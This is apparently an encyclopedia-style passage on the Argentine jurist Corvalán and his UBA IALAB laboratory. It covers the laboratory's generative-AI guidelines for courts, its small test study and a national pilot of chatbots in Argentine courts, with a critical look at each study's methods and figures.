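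The speech is his only known statement from 2025 or 2026 on the general direction of AI, and the reported remarks do not cover regulation. He has no known statements from those years on advanced AI or on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A UBA IALAB course list includes a reading on agents, but that shows only that the laboratory teaches the subject. No known text of his since 2018 discusses catastrophic risk. The 2023 guide cites *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk by the Center for Humane Technology about the dangers of AI, but only to support the point that new technologies bring new responsibilities.

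## Teaching, the IALAB laboratory and his present roles

Corvalán taught administrative law at UBA before he taught AI. He was a professor of administrative law by early 2018, but his exact rank is uncertain because the known descriptions of him say only "professor", while Argentine universities distinguish between full, associate and adjunct professors. In 2025 he had no seat on the law faculty's governing council and was not one of its senior officers, according to the Facultad de Derecho de la UBA's *Informe de gestión 2025* (2025). His influence there comes mainly from a postgraduate programme and from IALAB.

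### The programme on AI and law

UBA IALAB's *Programa de Actualización en Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, an undated flyer for the programme's second edition, lists Corvalán as director and Cecilia Danesi and Matías Puig as deputy directors. Puig was apparently also the laboratory's head of AI development. The flyer calls the programme the only postgraduate course in Spanish-speaking Latin America devoted entirely to AI's effect on law, but gives no evidence. Classes took place on Zoom. The teachers came from several countries and included programmers, economists and doctors as well as lawyers and judges.

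The course outline that IALAB prepared during the COVID-19 pandemic begins with how algorithms and machine learning work, then turns to human rights, personal data, discrimination, employment, health and chatbots. The part on courts includes COMPAS and ProPublica's investigation of it. The part on public administration divides AI into three levels: chatbots that deal with residents, software that handles internal paperwork, and prediction. Corvalán's own system, Prometea, had all three functions, so it seems to have shaped this classification.

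The intended students were lawyers, judges, public officials, company managers and programmers, of any age or seniority. The aim was to train lawyers who could join the teams that design or audit AI systems. To pass, students had to attend 75% of classes and write a project of up to 20 pages proposing a solution to a real problem.

They were to use the "Prometea experience" and its publications as a guide for this project. The publications are a poor model for testing a system because they report success rates without comparing them with a simple alternative. Still, a teacher's own work is a natural example, since students can question the person who built it. The outline also presents PretorIA, the Colombian Constitutional Court's project, as a high-impact experience, although the Court had still not put it into service at the end of 2020.

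### The laboratory's origins and partners

IALAB existed by November 2018, when it agreed to run the Colombian trial. Corvalán's biographical note from early that year does not mention it, which suggests that the laboratory began during 2018. But authors often write such notes months before publication, so late 2017 is also possible. It is unclear which faculty decision created the laboratory.

The usual description of Corvalán as IALAB's founder is plausible, since he was leading projects in its name from its first known year. He was its co-director in 2020, but it is uncertain who shared the post. By 2025 the faculty was calling him simply the director. The Facultad de Derecho de la UBA's *Acta N° 54* (2025) records the vice-dean using that title before the faculty's council on 1 July.

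Some of the laboratory's members work in the courts and have colleagues there who can try out new tools. Nieves Macchiavelli, an appeals judge in administrative and tax matters in the City of Buenos Aires, led an IALAB project on automating procedures and complaints about gender violence, according to Universidad Champagnat's *Plantel docente 2023* (2023). Sebastián Chumbita, who co-directed the 2024 summary of the laboratory's court guidelines, was a lawyer in the judiciary of the Province of Buenos Aires.

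The laboratory also works with provincial governments, including on the Neuquén summit. According to Cutral Co al Instante, Corvalán announced a second meeting there for 25 April, with Vijay Gadepally of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. He also said that he and his colleagues had worked with the United Nations, UNESCO, MIT and the Inter-American Development Bank. The bank published a study of Prometea, but "worked with" could mean anything from a joint project to a conference.

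Little is known about the laboratory's funding, including who pays for its staff and regular work. A private-sector alliance paid for work on the Colombian project, and the legal publisher Thomson Reuters La Ley issued a 2023 book with IALAB on the limits of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The 2023 guidelines for courts

The book led to the guidelines on generative AI, which Corvalán and his team wrote in about June 2023 and the laboratory published late that year. Besides forbidding courts to delegate decisions, Corvalán and his colleagues called for continuous training, measures to reduce known risks, an understanding of the models' limits, and an impact assessment suited to each area of use. They wanted human control before and after the model was used.

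Their strictest practical rule is that court staff should not give the model sensitive personal data or their institution's own data, and should learn to anonymise documents first. This requires more than deleting names, because someone who knows the people in a family dispute or a medical claim could recognise them from the facts. It also takes time, which reduces the benefit of using the model. In their shorter version, Corvalán and colleagues added that each institution should decide in advance who is responsible for incorrect or harmful text.

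To show why checking matters, they described *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which lawyers submitted precedents that ChatGPT had invented. To illustrate bias, they asked ChatGPT for stories that matched people of different nationalities with jobs and Buenos Aires neighbourhoods. They advised individual users and teams to review answers for stereotypes.

Much of the guide teaches people to write prompts, the instructions a user gives the model. The most elaborate technique is the "super prompt", which tells the model to act as three experts who debate a problem and agree on a recommendation. The user then asks it to play three more experts who attack the conclusion. This can bring up arguments a judge has overlooked. But all six experts come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

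The guidelines are not binding, but courts have used them to write their own rules. The Poder Judicial de Río Negro's *Protocolo de Buenas Prácticas* cites as its basis both IALAB's guide and the guidance that the United Kingdom's judiciary issued in December 2023. A catalogue from Universidad de los Andes lists the protocol as Acordada 15/2024, a formal rule of the province's highest court. The protocol is the clearest evidence of Corvalán's influence outside Buenos Aires.

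Lawyers still refer to the guidelines. *Entre algoritmos justicia*, a 2026 law article, cites them alongside newer work on AI in judicial decisions. There is no known published criticism of the guidelines specifically.

### Twenty-nine tests in seven jurisdictions

In May 2024 the laboratory published a study of generative AI's effects on work, *Evaluación del impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo*. For the part on courts, the laboratory ran 29 tests with JUFEJUS, the federal board of the highest courts of the provinces and the City of Buenos Aires. Teams of judges and court officials carried out the tests in the city and in the provinces of Mendoza, San Juan, Tierra del Fuego, Misiones, Tucumán and Buenos Aires.

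UBA IALAB's *Resultados Preliminares del Programa Piloto de Uso Estratégico y Responsable*, a report on a later pilot, states that generative AI achieved 77% "efficiency" on highly complex tasks, 38% on tasks of medium complexity and 28% on simple ones. Efficiency seems to mean the share of working time saved. In the one example given, identifying the objections in an appeal on constitutional grounds took a person about 25 minutes without AI and two and a half minutes with it, a saving of 90%.

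AI helped most with the hardest tasks. One likely reason is that a complex task often involves a long document, which a model can read in seconds, while a simple order takes a person so little time that there is little to save. But complex work is also the hardest to check. Someone has to read an appeal to be sure that the model has found every objection in it, and two and a half minutes is very little time for that. If the measurement left out checking, the real saving was much smaller.

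The number of tests is also small. If the 29 tests were spread evenly over three levels of complexity, each level would have fewer than ten, so a few unusual tasks could change the averages considerably. The laboratory acknowledged that results depended heavily on the user's skill and that the need to anonymise data limited what people could do. The tests make it credible that AI speeds up some court work, but the percentages are too uncertain for a court to use in planning its staffing.

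### The national pilot

The laboratory and JUFEJUS next tried to repeat the exercise with many more people. UBA IALAB's *Propuesta para el Programa Piloto* presented the plan in 2024 as a continuation of the guidelines and the May study. The laboratory's *Kit de documentos*, a set of materials for participants, includes a presentation dated 10 July 2024. The pilot covered courts across Argentina. Mendoza's courts, whose innovation laboratory was one of the organisers, published the preliminary results in March 2025.

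Volunteers first received basic training and a common method. They then used ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot for tasks in their own courts and recorded their requests and the answers in spreadsheets. The organisers collected 2,845 interactions in 1,007 spreadsheets, from judges, court secretaries and administrative staff at every level of the judiciary. Participants rated each result from 1 to 5 for quality and for time saved. UBA IALAB reported these averages:

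| Tool | Time | Quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 4.30 | 3.78 |
| Copilot | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| Others | 4.02 | 3.79 |

The laboratory described the ratings as highly positive, with averages above 4 for all tasks. No tool reached 4 for quality, so this can be true only of the ratings for time. In their comments, participants reported that the tools misread legal documents and answered specialised questions inaccurately, and some said that the time saved depended on how much checking a task needed.

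These results are the volunteers' opinions. Nobody timed a comparison group or counted errors, and people who volunteer for an AI pilot are probably more interested in the technology than their colleagues are. The volunteers also used versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from 2024 or earlier, so their quality ratings are a poor guide to current models.

Drafting made up 30.7% of the recorded uses, analysing information 17.3% and searching for information 11.7%, although the guidelines had warned that these models were not search engines. Assessment, the category closest to weighing evidence, made up only 3.2% of uses in second-instance courts and 2.8% in the highest courts, so volunteers there seldom tried one of the most sensitive uses the guidelines had listed.

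Some of the finer breakdowns look unreliable. The laboratory sorted the prompts by their legal vocabulary and divided most categories into three kinds of task, which came out almost exactly equal. Judgments, precautionary measures and legal opinions each made up 33.3% of the drafting prompts, and the prompts about evidence and those about legal research each split into near-equal thirds too. Real court work is unlikely to divide so evenly in so many categories, and the sorting method is a more likely cause. For courts with a single level of jurisdiction, the reported shares of 66.67%, 16.67% and 16.67% would fit a sample of only six uses.

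The pilot also exposed a confidentiality problem. Most court staff were using free accounts or ones they had arranged themselves, so their courts could not set the privacy terms or easily check what staff uploaded, and depended on each person to anonymise documents correctly. The laboratory proposed that the rules should cover security settings and audits where a court's technical department runs the system, and should concentrate on training and awareness of the risks where individuals choose their own tools.

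The laboratory's most debatable argument is that requirements to obtain authorisation for using AI, or to declare its use, could become obsolete because word processors and other office programs now include generative AI, sometimes switched on by default. A declaration covering every automatic suggestion in Word would tell people very little, but a person who loses a case has good reason to want to know if a model proposed the reasoning or compared the witnesses. The laboratory also wanted stricter safeguards for criminal judgments than for standardised debt claims, and a duty to disclose could vary in the same way.

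The laboratory planned to follow up with a model regulation for courts to adopt and new guidelines that would also cover AI agents. No later results from the pilot are known.

### Public office, tools and training

Judges and prosecutors in Argentina often teach at universities. Corvalán is less typical because he has also developed software for his own office and trained people who work in similar ones. The pilot brought these roles close together because its more than 30 supporting organisations included the innovation office of the Superior Court, which receives his legal opinions, and the Procuración General, whose lawyers defend the city government in cases on which his office advises. Their participation does not show that anyone acted improperly, and no published conflict-of-interest complaint about his combination of roles is known.

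Combining these roles has clear advantages. A deputy prosecutor general knows which documents his staff write repeatedly, and can test a tool on real files. Judges may also take advice on AI more seriously from someone who works in the justice system.

It also makes independent evaluation more important, which Corvalán demanded in 2018 for the most serious uses of AI. The laboratory had not made the tools in the pilot, so it had less reason to favour them than it had with Prometea. But it had written the guidelines, helped design the method and train the volunteers, and reported the results. An outside group that timed the work and counted errors could settle questions that the laboratory's own studies have left open.

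### His academic posts in 2026

On 25 June 2025, Corvalán spoke with the dean of the Facultad de Derecho de la UBA, Leandro Vergara, about using generative AI in teaching, research and assessment. The faculty identified him as IALAB's director, which is the most recent firm evidence of his academic position. He probably still holds the post, but no known document from 2026 confirms it. A separate UBA centre for technology and teaching also trained the faculty's professors on the subject, through a series of talks later in 2025.

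His posts abroad are less certain. In 2025 Cutral Co al Instante described him as academic director of several postgraduate programmes on AI and law at UBA, the University of Salamanca in Spain and the Collège de Paris, a private education group. The Collège is separate from the University of Paris 1, where he was previously a visiting professor. The site does not name the programmes or say when he became their director, and neither foreign institution is known to have confirmed the posts.

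The same report lists the United Nations, the Organization of American States, Oxford and MIT among the places where he has lectured, but he has no known personal appointment as an adviser to an international body in 2026.
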